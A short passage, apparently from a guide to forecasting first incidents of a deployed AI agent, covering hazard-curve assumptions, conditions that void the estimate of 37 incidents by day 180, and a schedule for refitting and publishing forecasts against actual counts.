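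If the hazard is constant and failures are independent, the 95% range for first incidents by day 180 is about 21 to 53, allowing for both chance and uncertainty in the rate. The falling and rising hazard curves give counts close to the ends of that range, so the choice of curve matters about as much as chance over this period. The shared fault gives a count far outside the range, so the operator should plan for it separately rather than average it into the forecast.

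5. State what would void the estimate. The forecast of 37 no longer applies if the operator changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the agent's permissions, if the mix of customers' tasks shifts noticeably, or if staff start detecting or judging incidents differently. It also lapses if the first 30 days bring fewer than 5 or more than 21 first incidents, when the constant hazard predicts about 13.

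6. Set a date for the next estimate. The operator refits the curves on day 180, or earlier if one of those conditions occurs, and publishes the old forecast next to the actual count.
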